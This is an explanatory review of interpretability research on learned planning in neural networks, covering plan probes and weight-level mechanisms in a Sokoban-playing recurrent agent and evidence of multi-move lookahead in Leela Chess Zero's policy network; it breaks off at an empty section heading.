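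In one level the researchers designed, the decoded plan after the first pass sends the upper-left box down into a corridor and along it to the central target. This is the shortest route, but the box would block the corridor, so the agent couldn't get behind it to push it along or reach another box lower down. Over the next few passes, the plan changes to a longer route that lets the agent finish the level. In other levels, the network reassigns boxes to different targets when two routes conflict.

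Bush and colleagues take such revisions as signs that the network evaluates its plans. But these examples come from levels built to make the process visible, and a change from a bad plan to a good one doesn't show what caused the change. They also held the agent still for five steps, or 15 passes, in 1,000 levels. On average, the plans decoded from the last layer predicted the agent's later behavior steadily better over those passes.

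### Editing the plan

To test whether the agent uses these representations, Bush and colleagues steered it with the probes' weight vectors. For example, adding the vector for "right" to the state at a square pushes the network to represent that square as one from which a box will go right. They built 200 levels in which the agent had a short and a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which one box had a short and a long route to a target. Each set had 25 designs, each in eight rotated or mirrored versions.

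In every level, the researchers added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, which it would normally avoid. As a control, they used random vectors of about the same size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
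|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Part of this effect may come from blocking the short route. Random vectors also redirected the agent's own route in about 30% of cases, though the rate varied greatly between sets of vectors. But the edit supplied only the first direction of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest, and the decoded plans in the examples shown did switch to the new route. The box result in layer 3 is the most convincing because random vectors almost never produced it.

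Taufeeque and colleagues tried a similar experiment on ordinary hard levels, where they found that they needed a more precise edit. If **h** is the state, **p** the probe's vector for the desired direction and α a target score, they replaced **h** with

**h** + (**p** / ‖**p**‖²) · max(0, α − **h**·**p**).

The edit makes the smallest change to the state that raises the probe's score to α, and makes no change if the score is already high enough. The researchers also set the scores of the other directions to zero. The box-direction edit changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. Edits seemed less likely to work when they would push a box into an obvious dead end. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing a dead end.

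Editing the agent's direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by a looser count. Bush and colleagues succeeded in 90% or more of cases, but they used levels where the agent's route was the only real choice. In ordinary levels, the box plan usually determines where the agent has to walk, so changing the agent's direction alone has less influence. The effects were also temporary. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a poor plan and then stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

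### More depth from extra passes

In the 2024 study, the box-direction probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, although the network makes only nine layer updates per move. The plan can exceed what nine updates could build because the recurrent state lets the network continue its computation from previous moves. The researchers left the first five steps of each level out of the probe's training and test data because the plan was still forming then.

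Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. The six steps gave the network 18 extra passes, or 54 layer updates, during which the decoded plans grew longer and more accurate. The benefit was larger on levels with longer solutions. Some of it came from delaying the first box. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it otherwise pushed that box onto a target about four steps too early. In one such level, it began moving box A to its target and blocked the way for box B, but with the six extra steps it pushed the boxes in an order that left room for all of them.

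Waiting longer doesn't always help the agent. The gain shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. The agent solved one larger level when it waited up to 16 steps but failed when it waited 32 or more, though it needed 128 steps to solve another level.

The trained agent also gained time without being forced to wait. It sometimes walked in a small circle without touching a box. Each step reduces the reward, so training should have removed this habit if it had no use. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. On hard levels, the F1 score of the decoded plan was 0.51 at the start of a cycle, compared with 0.68 at the same point in episodes without one. The score rose by about 0.0096 per step during cycles, compared with 0.0060 otherwise.

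That comparison is not quite fair, because cycles may happen on harder levels and a poor plan has more room to improve. The interventions are better evidence. Making the agent wait six steps before it moved removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced each cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents that could choose to stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving. As that penalty shrank, the agents stood still more often, while the total number of cycling and waiting steps stayed roughly constant.

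The agent does not seem to represent that it is pacing. A probe for this scored an F1 of only 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a baseline that always answers yes. Training probably favoured delay when the plan was incomplete, without giving the network a separate representation of a decision to wait.

### How the weights store and extend a plan

The probes show where the network stores its plan but not how it builds one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of that process to the weights of the agent from the 2024 study. They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers and found that many can be read without a probe. One channel, for example, is active on squares from which the agent will push a box down. They classified 59 channels as path channels, of which 20 represent box movements, 10 represent agent movements and 29 represent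 mixtures of directions. The other 37 hold information such as target locations and the next action, or have no clear meaning.

To check this division, they erased the state a group of channels carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels this way reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due to the number of channels. Directly changing the box-movement channels altered the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the probe. For agent movements, the rates were 53.2% for the channels and 20.7% for the probe.

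If a box is at row 1, column 1, and a target is at row 3, column 3, one route pushes the box down twice and then right twice. The network represents this route with positive values in a "down" channel at squares (1,1) and (2,1), and in a "right" channel at (3,1) and (3,2).

The weights applied to the board input start the plan at both ends by activating path channels on a few squares around the box and around the target. Plan-extension kernels then lengthen these pieces. If the down channel is active at (1,1), the box will arrive at (2,1), so a forward kernel activates the down channel there too. Another kernel activates the right channel at (2,1), in case the box should turn. Backward kernels extend the plan from the target. A right push from (3,2) requires the box to have come from (3,1) by a push to the right or from (2,2) by a push down, so the kernels activate the right channel at (3,1)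 and the down channel at (2,2).

These kernels therefore contain part of the rules of the game, namely where a box lands after each push, although nobody gave the network a model of the rules. The kernels for going straight have larger weights than those for turning, so plans tend to continue in a straight line until something stops them.

Targets, walls and squares next to boxes stop a plan by adding negative values that cancel the spreading activation. When the agent makes a move, the changed board cancels the part of the plan for that move in a similar way, leaving the plan from the new position.

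Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network handles this with separate channels for roughly the next ten steps and for later ones. Each layer updates its memory *c* and its output *h* by

*c*ₙₑ𝓌 = *f* · *c*ₒₗ𝒹 + *i* · *j*  and  *h* = *o* · tanh(*c*ₙₑ𝓌),

where the network computes *f*, *i*, *j* and *o* afresh for every square and channel. The values of *f* and *j* lie between 0 and 1, so they work like valves. Suppose that one box must go right from a square now and another must go down from it later. While the short-term right channel is active, it keeps *j* close to zero in the short-term down channel, and the later push stays in a long-term channel. Once the first push is over, *j* rises and the later plan moves into the short-term channel.

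The last stage turns the plan into an action. The agent-movement channels copy the box plan, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand to push. Four other channels, one per direction, pick out the action planned at the agent's current square, and another four spread it across the whole board for the output layers to use. Changing these last four channels produced the intended action 99.7% of the time.

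### A choice between two routes, pass by pass

The box in the example could just as well go right first and then down. If the network kept both routes, it would have two conflicting instructions for the box's first push. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the network on a level with two equally good routes for its first eight passes, which cover the first two moves and part of the third.

| Pass | What happens in the path channels |
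|---|---|
| 2 | Pieces of both routes are present near the box and the target. On the box's square, "down" and "right" are about equally active. |
| 3 to 5 | The kernels extend the pieces straight ahead and around corners. Negative values stop them at the target and at obstacles. |
| 6 | "Down" suppresses "right" on the box's square. |
| 7 and 8 | The kernels continue to extend and strengthen the remaining route. |

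A winner-takes-all mechanism selects the direction at pass 6. Each short-term box channel strengthens itself and weakens the channels for other directions on the same square, so even a small lead grows until only one direction remains. In this network, the down channel strengthens itself slightly more than the right channel does, which breaks the tie. The long-term channels are not part of this mechanism, so the network can hold plans for later alongside the next push.

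When the researchers set the weights between the down and right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This is a strong test because removing a specific set of connections produced the specific failure that the explanation predicts.

### Backtracking from a dead end

The kernels that extend a plan can also undo it. Taufeeque and colleagues show this on a 20×20 level where the backward chain from the target reaches a junction and can go straight up or turn left. The kernels for going straight are stronger, so the chain goes up, turns at one wall and runs into another.

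At the second wall, the right channel becomes strongly negative, and the kernels spread this negative value back along the chain as they would a positive one. The failed route's activation at the junction weakens until the alternative can take over. The new chain then meets the one coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network did not backtrack, and its plan ran through the wall.

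The researchers repeated the intervention on 512 levels, at points where part of a plan had suddenly lost more than half its activation next to a negative square. Making the negative square positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure partly to the winner-takes-all mechanism, which also produces negative values in short-term channels.

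This would explain many of the revisions that Bush and colleagues saw. The corridor level is harder to explain because no wall stops the box there. The plan fails because the box would block the agent. Something must produce a negative signal there too, but the weight-level account explains this kind of obstruction much less clearly than it explains walls.

### Whether the agent searches

The two Taufeeque papers differ on whether the agent searches. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. A probe could read the expected reward of the whole position almost perfectly, but the researchers found no sign of separate values for competing plans. The time the agent needed to solve a level was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

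In the winner-takes-all mechanism, the network holds two routes at once, and a known set of weights selects one. If search means comparing several paths and choosing among them, this network searches, at least over routes for a single box. The transformer that climbs a tree from its goal, by contrast, follows only one path.

The network's comparison of routes is crude, though. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes already in its state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. The network normally chooses short routes because they connect sooner, and it doesn't seem to measure their length at all.

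This matters for their claim that the agent is a real example of a mesa-optimizer. They argue that the activations in the path channels act as a value function, with positive value coming from targets and negative value from obstacles. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an objective represented inside the system. The attraction of targets fits this fairly well, but the preference for short routes, which the training reward encouraged, exists only in the speed at which plans spread. The agent is perhaps best described as a searcher with a partial and rather implicit objective.

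### When plans appear during training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the two future-move concepts, and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved if it waited five steps before moving. The two measures were strongly correlated. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the plan representations in its last layer were well formed, at about the same stage as it became able to improve its plans while waiting.

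We would expect this if the agent used the time to plan. But many things improve together early in training, so the correlation would be weak evidence of planning without the plan edits.

In the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, most of the gain from waiting appeared within the first 70 million of 2 billion steps. The winner-takes-all weights developed even earlier. To track them, the 2025 paper computed

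(*s* − *x*) / (|*s*| + |*x*|),

where *s* is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and *x* the average weight to channels for other directions. The value is +1 when channels strengthen themselves and suppress their rivals, and −1 in the opposite case. It was about −1 during the first 10 million steps, when both kinds of weight were close to zero, and reached +1 at 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. After that the weights grew but the pattern stayed the same.

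The benefit of waiting kept increasing slightly until about 200 million steps. It then levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones, even though the agent kept getting better at the game. The researchers speculate that the agent had learned when to take extra time on its own. If so, the gain from forced waiting can underestimate how much a network plans, because a network that already takes extra time when it needs to benefits less from being made to wait.

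### Other networks and larger levels

Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random starting points, and the winner-takes-all pattern in most of them. Training therefore seems to produce this method fairly consistently, at least for this architecture.

A weaker form of planning also appears in smaller versions of the agent. DRC(1,1) has one layer and makes one pass per move. The 2024 study could decode a plan from it with an F1 score of 0.72, but the long-range predictions were worse. The agent also paced in cycles at the start of levels, and forcing it to wait removed about 60% of those cycles.

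A ResNet carries no state between moves, so it has to rebuild its plan at every move. Still, a probe on all of its layers predicted box moves with an F1 score of 0.84 and was about 80% accurate for moves 50 steps away, so recurrence is not necessary for representing a long plan. The ResNet's plans did not improve as a level went on, and it solved 59.4% of medium levels, while DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% with less than half as many parameters. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, and preliminary probing results from an agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man. They say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban suits convolutional networks unusually well because a push moves a box one square, the same distance that a kernel moves information.

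The planning part of the DRC applies the same kernels at every square, so it can run on boards of any size. Only the output layers are tied to the 10×10 grid. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced these layers with simple probes that read the next action, then tested the agent on levels from public collections. It solved 64 of the 484 levels that were larger than 10×10 in both dimensions. Size wasn't the only difficulty, since it solved only 221 of the 486 levels that fitted the original grid. It solved plain zig-zag corridors up to 15×15 squares but failed on larger ones, however long it waited.

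The weight-level account explains this failure. Activation fades as a plan gets longer, and training on small boards never required it to travel further. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the agent solve zig-zag levels up to 25×25. But with a factor of 1.4 on a 40×40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop, and the network could not backtrack out of it.

The agent sometimes leaves one box halfway and works on another to save steps. The researchers can't yet explain how it decides to do this, or why moving the agent by a single square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes makes it choose a different and worse plan.

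## The third move in Leela's chess network

The Sokoban agents can keep working on a plan while they act, but the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, has to choose each move in one forward pass. The value of a move also often depends on the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network represents the move it will make after that reply and uses it to choose the present one. They call the present move the first move, the opponent's reply the second and the network's follow-up the third.

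In the paper's main example, it is White's turn and Black's king is on h8. (The letter gives a square's column and the number gives its row.) White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn from h7, which opens the h column. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The first move gives away a knight, so it makes sense only because the third move is checkmate.

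### A network trained to predict the result of a search

The full Leela engine combines its network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and counts how often it visits each one. The network guides the search through a policy head, which gives every legal move a probability, and a value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Moves with a high probability or good predicted results get more visits, and the engine plays the most visited move. Jenner and colleagues switched the search off, so any lookahead they found had to take place inside the network.

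Search did shape the training, however. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain that the policy head learns to match the share of the search's visits that each move received. If the search spent 90% of its visits on the knight move, the network should give that move a probability of 90%. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches guided by an earlier network, so it had to predict in one pass the result of a search through many positions. Looking ahead would help with this, but so would having learned many tactical patterns.

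The network plays well without search. A bot using only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. That is below the best human players but far above most amateurs. Sandmann and colleagues got lower ratings for the version studied here, about 2100 to 2300 depending on the time limit, though their bot chose its opening moves partly at random.

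The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 109 million parameters and 24 attention heads per layer. Each of the 64 squares has its own residual stream of 768 numbers, and every square can attend to every other. The input encodes which piece is on each square and which other squares some type of piece could reach from there in one move. The network is therefore given some of the geometry of chess, but it has to learn the consequences of moves.

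The policy head scores a move using only the final vectors at the square the piece leaves (the source) and the square where it lands (the target). Jenner and colleagues therefore hypothesized that the network might also store future moves on the squares they involve. If so, information about the rook move should be on d4 or h4.

Later work on related networks supports the idea that location is meaningful. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the later layers of BT4, a newer Leela network, the features that most influence a move are concentrated on its source and target squares. *Chessformer* (2026) describes features for tactics such as forks and pins that are most active on the squares involved. Both findings mainly concern the current position and move, so they make the hypothesis about future moves plausible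 but don't test it.

Jenner and colleagues made one change to the network, fine-tuning it to use only the current position. The original takes the last eight positions as input, and altering a whole history convincingly would have been difficult. The fine-tuned network remained as strong as the original, both on their puzzles and in games against it.

### How a weaker network selected the puzzles

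Many chess positions don't require calculation, and people often judge them by general principles. Jenner and colleagues therefore started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning first move and comes with a principal variation at least three moves long.

The researchers used a much weaker Leela network, Little Demon 2, to remove puzzles that simple rules could solve. It has 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 as many as the network under study. Each puzzle had to meet three conditions.

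| Network | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | It gives each of the player's moves in the principal variation a probability of at most 10% | The moves are hard to find |
| Strong | It gives each of those moves at least 50% | The network solves the puzzle, so researchers know which line to look for |
| Weak | It gives the opponent's reply at least 50% | The reply is obvious, so there is only one third move to look for |

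About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at puzzles and did not tune them on the interpretability results. However, early results did influence their decision to filter. In a post about the project, Jenner writes that their first experiments on ordinary tactical puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects, and that the results became cleaner as soon as they discarded the puzzles a weak network could solve. Filtering was a sensible way to find lookahead if it exists, but the effect sizes therefore describe a small and carefully chosen set of positions.

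The filter also can't guarantee that a puzzle requires lookahead. Some of the remaining puzzles may depend on patterns that the small network could not store but a network 280 times larger could.

### How the weaker network selected the altered boards

The researchers also used the weak network to help choose the altered boards for activation patching. When they instead patched in activations from another puzzle in the set, many parts of the network seemed important, which did little to show where lookahead occurred.

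For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred candidate boards, each with one change. They added a pawn to an empty square, removed a pawn, or moved another piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if it lowered the strong network's probability for the original best move to below 10%, while the weak network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2. They also discarded boards that became clearly better for the player, since the original move might have become less likely only because a stronger one had appeared. From the rest, they chose the board that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

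The main example alters h6, which lies between h4 and the king on h8. A piece there blocks the rook's check, so the knight sacrifice no longer works, although g6 and h4 are unchanged. This should affect a network that uses the rook move, but would hardly affect one that evaluates the knight move only by how the squares around g6 look.

### Patching the square where the rook will land

Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the original board, replaced its activations with those from the altered board, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much each replacement lowered the log odds of the correct first move.

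Two of the results follow from the network's design. In early layers, the largest effect came from the altered square (h6 in the example), because the boards differ only there at the input. In late layers, it came from the first move's target square (g6), which the policy head reads directly.

In the middle layers, however, the third move's target square became important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. In the example, this square is h4, which is empty on both boards and is not involved in the knight's move.

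For comparison, the researchers found the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, leaving out the altered square and the two target squares. These maxima averaged 0.55 in layer 10, enough to lower a probability of 50% to about 37%. This comparison favours the other squares, because the largest of 61 effects will often be high by chance. The third move's target square still had more than three times the effect, so patching another nearby square would probably not have had as large an effect.

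This is good evidence that the network needs information stored at h4 to choose the knight move. It is less certain that this information comes from working out the rook move. A commenter on Jenner's post objected that a network that had only learned this combination as a pattern would also have to check that h4 was available to the rook.

### A head that connects the two squares

If the network stores information about the rook move at h4, something has to carry it to g6, where the policy head uses it. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other.

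An attention head assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares (64 × 64), which determines how much information one square receives from the other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 carried information from the third move's target to the first move's target (h4 to g6 in the example). Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time", because it goes from a later move to an earlier one.

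In slightly more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this single weight to zero reduced the correct move's log odds by over 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so the result singles out one route very precisely. The timing also fits, because the third move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's target square matters most after layer 12.

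The same connection also affects the network's assessment of the position. Ablating L12H12 reduced the log odds of the value head's win probability by 0.49.

Still, the reduction exceeded 1.5 in just over 10% of the puzzles and was smaller or absent in the rest. In those puzzles, other heads may carry the information, or take over when L12H12 fails. L12H12 is therefore best seen as one route by which information about the third move reaches the first, and Jenner and colleagues say there may be others.

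### Heads that follow the movement of the pieces

To look ahead, the network must also work out what the rook would do on h4. Jenner and colleagues found attention heads that could help with this. In a "rook head", each square attends mostly to the squares a rook could reach from it, and knight and bishop heads work the same way. By inspecting attention patterns, they identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360. They left out kings and pawns, which were harder to study, and queens, which the network seems to handle mainly by combining rook and bishop heads.

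To test whether these heads compute the consequences of the third move, the researchers blocked the information that the heads for the relevant piece carry out of the move's target square. In the main example, this means blocking everything the 29 rook heads carry out of h4 but leaving the connection to d4 intact, so that the network could still represent the rook's move from d4 to h4 but not its effect on the king.

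The test used only puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the third move, so that there were still later moves to work out. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces had little effect, and so did blocking a random square in the heads for the right piece. The network therefore depends on a specific combination of square and piece type, and in the example that combination doesn't exist on the board until the third move.

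The 60% figure does not show that these heads matter more than L12H12, because the L12H12 test removed only one attention weight, while blocking a square in 29 heads removes about 1,800.

These heads also help with moves that require no lookahead beyond the present turn. For example, Lin and colleagues studied a position in which a queen can give checkmate at once because a bishop on d3 protects it on h7. They found three attention features that carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7, and cutting these connections lowered the probability of the mating move from 28.75% to 23.35%. It seems likely that the network learned to track where pieces can go now, and uses the same heads to track where they could go after a future move.

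### Reading the third move with a probe

The interventions show that the third move's target square matters, but not that the network marks it as the square of a future move. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to find it. An attention head scores a pair of squares by multiplying each square's vector by a learned matrix and taking the dot product of the two results. Since L12H12 often gives its highest score to the pair g6 and h4, the relation between the two vectors seemed to contain the information they wanted. They gave their probe the same form:

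P(*t*₃ = *y* | *t*₁) = softmax over *y* of [ (*U***h**(*y*)) · (*V***h**(*t*₁)) + *c* ].

Here *t*₁ and *t*₃ are the target squares of the first and third moves, and **h**(*y*) is the vector at square *y* after the layer under study. Training sets the matrices *U* and *V* and the bias *c*. In the example, *t*₁ is g6, so the probe compares the vector at g6 with the vector at each of the 64 squares, and it is right if h4 gets the highest score. The probe is called bilinear because its score is linear in each vector separately. A linear probe applied to one square at a time couldn't make this comparison.

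A second probe with the same form but separate weights then predicts the source square from the target square. In the example, it should pick d4.

After layer 12, the first probe identified the third move's target square in 92% of the test puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, and random guessing would give about 1.6%. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer, which is consistent with the network building up this information during the forward pass. L12H12 may also contribute to the peak after layer 12, because copying information from h4 to g6 should make the two vectors easier to match.

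The comparison with a random network doesn't rule out that the probe computes the third move itself, using what the trained network represents about the current position, such as which lines are open. This possibility is harder to dismiss here than for the Sokoban probes that Bush and colleagues used, because *U* and *V* contain about 49,000 numbers and those probes had only 160 weights.

Jenner made a similar assessment in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, a podcast interview with Filan from late 2024. He said that with only the probe, he would be "pretty worried about any actual mechanistic claims". The interventions show that the network uses something, but they require interpretation before they count as evidence of lookahead. The two kinds of evidence support each other because they have opposite weaknesses.

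The Sokoban evidence is stronger because the researchers edited the agent's plan and it followed the new route. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from Leela's activations often makes it play badly, but so do random changes of similar size. His team had no experiment in which adding a vector made the network change its move to suit a different future.

### Solved puzzles and sacrifices

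The set contains only puzzles that the network solves. Jenner and colleagues explain that when the network fails, researchers don't know which line it might be following, so they can't look for it. Testing only solved puzzles leaves open whether the same signs would appear when the network gets the answer wrong. Sandmann and colleagues later found similar patterns, with somewhat smaller effects, in puzzles where an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not.

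The selection also favoured sacrifices. The first two moves land on the same square, as when the knight goes to g6 and the pawn captures it there, in 83% of the selected puzzles and 47% of the original set. Puzzles with sacrifices probably passed the filter more often because they are harder for the weak network.

The effects are generally much weaker in the other 17% of puzzles, about 3,800. Patching still shows the same overall pattern in these puzzles, with the third move's target square important in the middle layers. But the result for L12H12 does not hold, because zeroing the 4,095 other weights did more damage than zeroing the weight between the two target squares.

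Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles into finer categories. L12H12 is most important when the first two moves share a target square and the third lands elsewhere, as in the main example. When all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. When neither the reply nor the third move lands on the first move's target square, no single head has a strong effect.

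L12H12 is therefore a mechanism for certain sacrifices rather than a general channel for information about future moves. The third move's target square seems to matter more generally, but nobody has identified a comparable route for the information in puzzles without a capture on the first square.

### The missing second move

A line of play includes the opponent's reply, and in the example the rook gives check only because that reply moved the pawn off the h column. Yet Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect for the second move's target square. In most puzzles the first two moves have the same target square, so the second move's effect can't be tested separately, but the effect was also missing in puzzles where the squares differ. Cruz also found no significant direct role for the second move when its target square was different, although probes suggested that the network has some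 information about that move.

Jenner and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the filter kept only puzzles with an obvious reply, so the network may need little computation to find it. Second, removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move worse. If patching made the network lose track of the pawn's capture, the knight move might still look as good, so the log odds would not fall.

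The second explanation convincingly accounts for why this measurement would miss the opponent's reply, though it isn't evidence that the network considers that reply. The experiments show that the present move depends on information about a later move by the same player, but not that the network goes through the moves in order, from the knight's check to the capture to the rook's mate. There may be more to find, since Jenner mentions a head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but the team did not study this head closely enough to include it in the paper.

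The network seems to store most of the relevant information on the target squares of moves rather than their source squares, for the first move as well as the third. The researchers do not know why. The policy head uses both squares alike, so one might expect the source square d4 to matter as much as the target square h4.

### One line of play, and an unknown algorithm

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares lines of play, which they list as a limitation of their work. Their puzzles were poorly suited to such a test because the filter had removed positions with several good continuations.

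Jenner says a network could look ahead without searching by examining a single promising line and, if the line turns out badly, falling back on a safe move chosen by a heuristic. He strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but his evidence was anecdotal. In a few positions where either of two first moves led to the same checkmate, the network's evaluation stayed high when the team interfered with one of the moves and dropped when they interfered with both. The team never tested this in a proper experiment because it was hard to find many such positions automatically. Cruz later studied rival lines, along with the fifth and seventh moves.

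Researchers don't know what algorithm the network uses, even for a single line of play. Jenner told Filan that it might start from a possible checkmate and choose a move that prepares it, or it might evaluate each possible first move by its best follow-up. The experiments fit both explanations. By comparison, researchers can say what every layer of the tree-climbing transformer contributes. Lin and colleagues report that their method recovers lookahead in an example from BT4 and shows a more complete chain of computation. This suggests that a fuller account is possible, but one example does not establish how the network usually works.

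Jenner also doubts that Leela contains a compact representation of its objective that someone could read or replace, which matters for whether it counts as an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The experiments did not look for such a representation, and he writes that they could not have distinguished a network that aims to win from one with another goal closely correlated with winning.

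### How much the network looks ahead

Lookahead probably helps more in chess than in most tasks, and it helps more in the selected puzzles than in most chess positions. Jenner told Filan that the interventions have no effect even in some of these puzzles. The team examined several of them by hand and could usually explain the result, but he accepted that this might not persuade readers. In his post, he writes that the mechanisms seem much less common in randomly chosen positions, although this is also an informal observation. He adds that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game.

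Filan asked whether the network fails to look ahead in such cases or whether the methods fail to detect it. Jenner guessed that lookahead is probably always going on "to some extent", because it may be difficult for a network to switch a circuit off completely in some positions and on in others. In many positions, heuristics would already determine the move, so removing the lookahead would not change it.

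If he is right, the share of positions in which an intervention changes the move measures only how often lookahead is decisive, and lookahead may occur far more often. The existing experiments can't confirm this, because they detect lookahead mainly by removing it and measuring the damage. The probe doesn't depend on damage to the output, but Jenner and colleagues trained and tested it only on puzzles with a forced reply and one correct third move. Ordinary positions usually have several reasonable continuations, so researchers would first have to decide which future move the probe should find.

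## Longer lines, rival lines and overridden solutions in Leela

Jenner and colleagues showed that Leela's choice of move can depend on information about the player's next move, the third in the line. Cruz repeated their experiments on the same fine-tuned network for the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. He then looked for positions where the network considers two lines at once.

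### Sorting puzzles by target squares

The effect of head L12H12 had depended on whether the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, so Cruz sorted the puzzles by the squares on which the moves land. Each move gets a digit for its target square, starting at 1. A new square takes the next number, and a move to an earlier square repeats that square's number. The knight sacrifice on g6 is type 112, because the pawn captures the knight on its square and the rook then lands elsewhere. In type 122, the third move captures the piece that the opponent has just moved. In type 123, the three moves land on different squares.

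Longer lines have longer labels, such as 11223 and 11233. In 11223, the opponent's fourth move captures the piece that made the third move, and the player's fifth move lands on a new square. In 11233, the opponent's fourth move goes to a new square, and the player captures there on the fifth.

### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz trained probes to find the target square of each future move and compared them with probes on a network with random weights. In puzzles of type 1123456, accuracy fell for more distant moves, and the probe for the seventh move did only slightly better than its counterpart on the random network. But in puzzles of type 12345, the opponent's fourth move was harder to predict than the player's fifth.

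Patching gave similar results. Replacing the activations at the fifth move's target square noticeably lowered the log odds of the correct first move in most five-move types. The effect for the seventh move was small but present in most types. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's lookahead.

Part of the drop may come from the data, because the 2,200 or so seven-move puzzles passed a looser filter. The weak network could give the correct first move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's reply didn't have to be obvious. Cruz only required the strong network to favour the first three moves of the line. If the network would have played a different seventh move, there was no reason to expect the puzzle's seventh move to appear in its activations.

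The size of the effect also depends on the type of puzzle. The last three moves of the line predict it fairly well:

| Last three moves | Example for the third move | Example for the fifth move | Effect of patching the last target square |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player continues elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
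| The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

The order held only partly for the seventh move, where the first two patterns had about the same effect.

Cruz describes this regularity without explaining it. One plausible reason is that letting the opponent take a piece often makes sense only because of what follows. In type 11223, the player loses a piece after the third move, and the fifth move may justify the loss. In type 11233, the fifth move takes a piece that the opponent has just put within reach, which a simple rule might anticipate.

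L12H12 follows much the same pattern. In type 11223, it carries information from the fifth move's target square to those of the first and third moves. In a few seven-move types, it carries a little from the seventh move's target square. Cruz infers that the head responds to a capture followed by a move elsewhere, anywhere in the line. That would make the head a reusable mechanism rather than a rule about the third move. One exception is type 12334, where the head should mainly carry information from the fifth move but carries it from the third.

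The head also matters more when the line ends in checkmate. In five-move lines without checkmate, another head in the same layer, L12H17, performs more of the same function.

Types 122 and 123 may lack a dominant head for different reasons. In type 122, the third move's target square has little effect, so there may be little information to carry. In type 123 the square does matter, so the information must reach the first move. Several heads may each carry part of it, in which case patching them one at a time would show only small effects. For some five-move types that also lack a dominant head, Cruz suggests that the processing may be distributed or that other components may play a role.

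### Two lines at once

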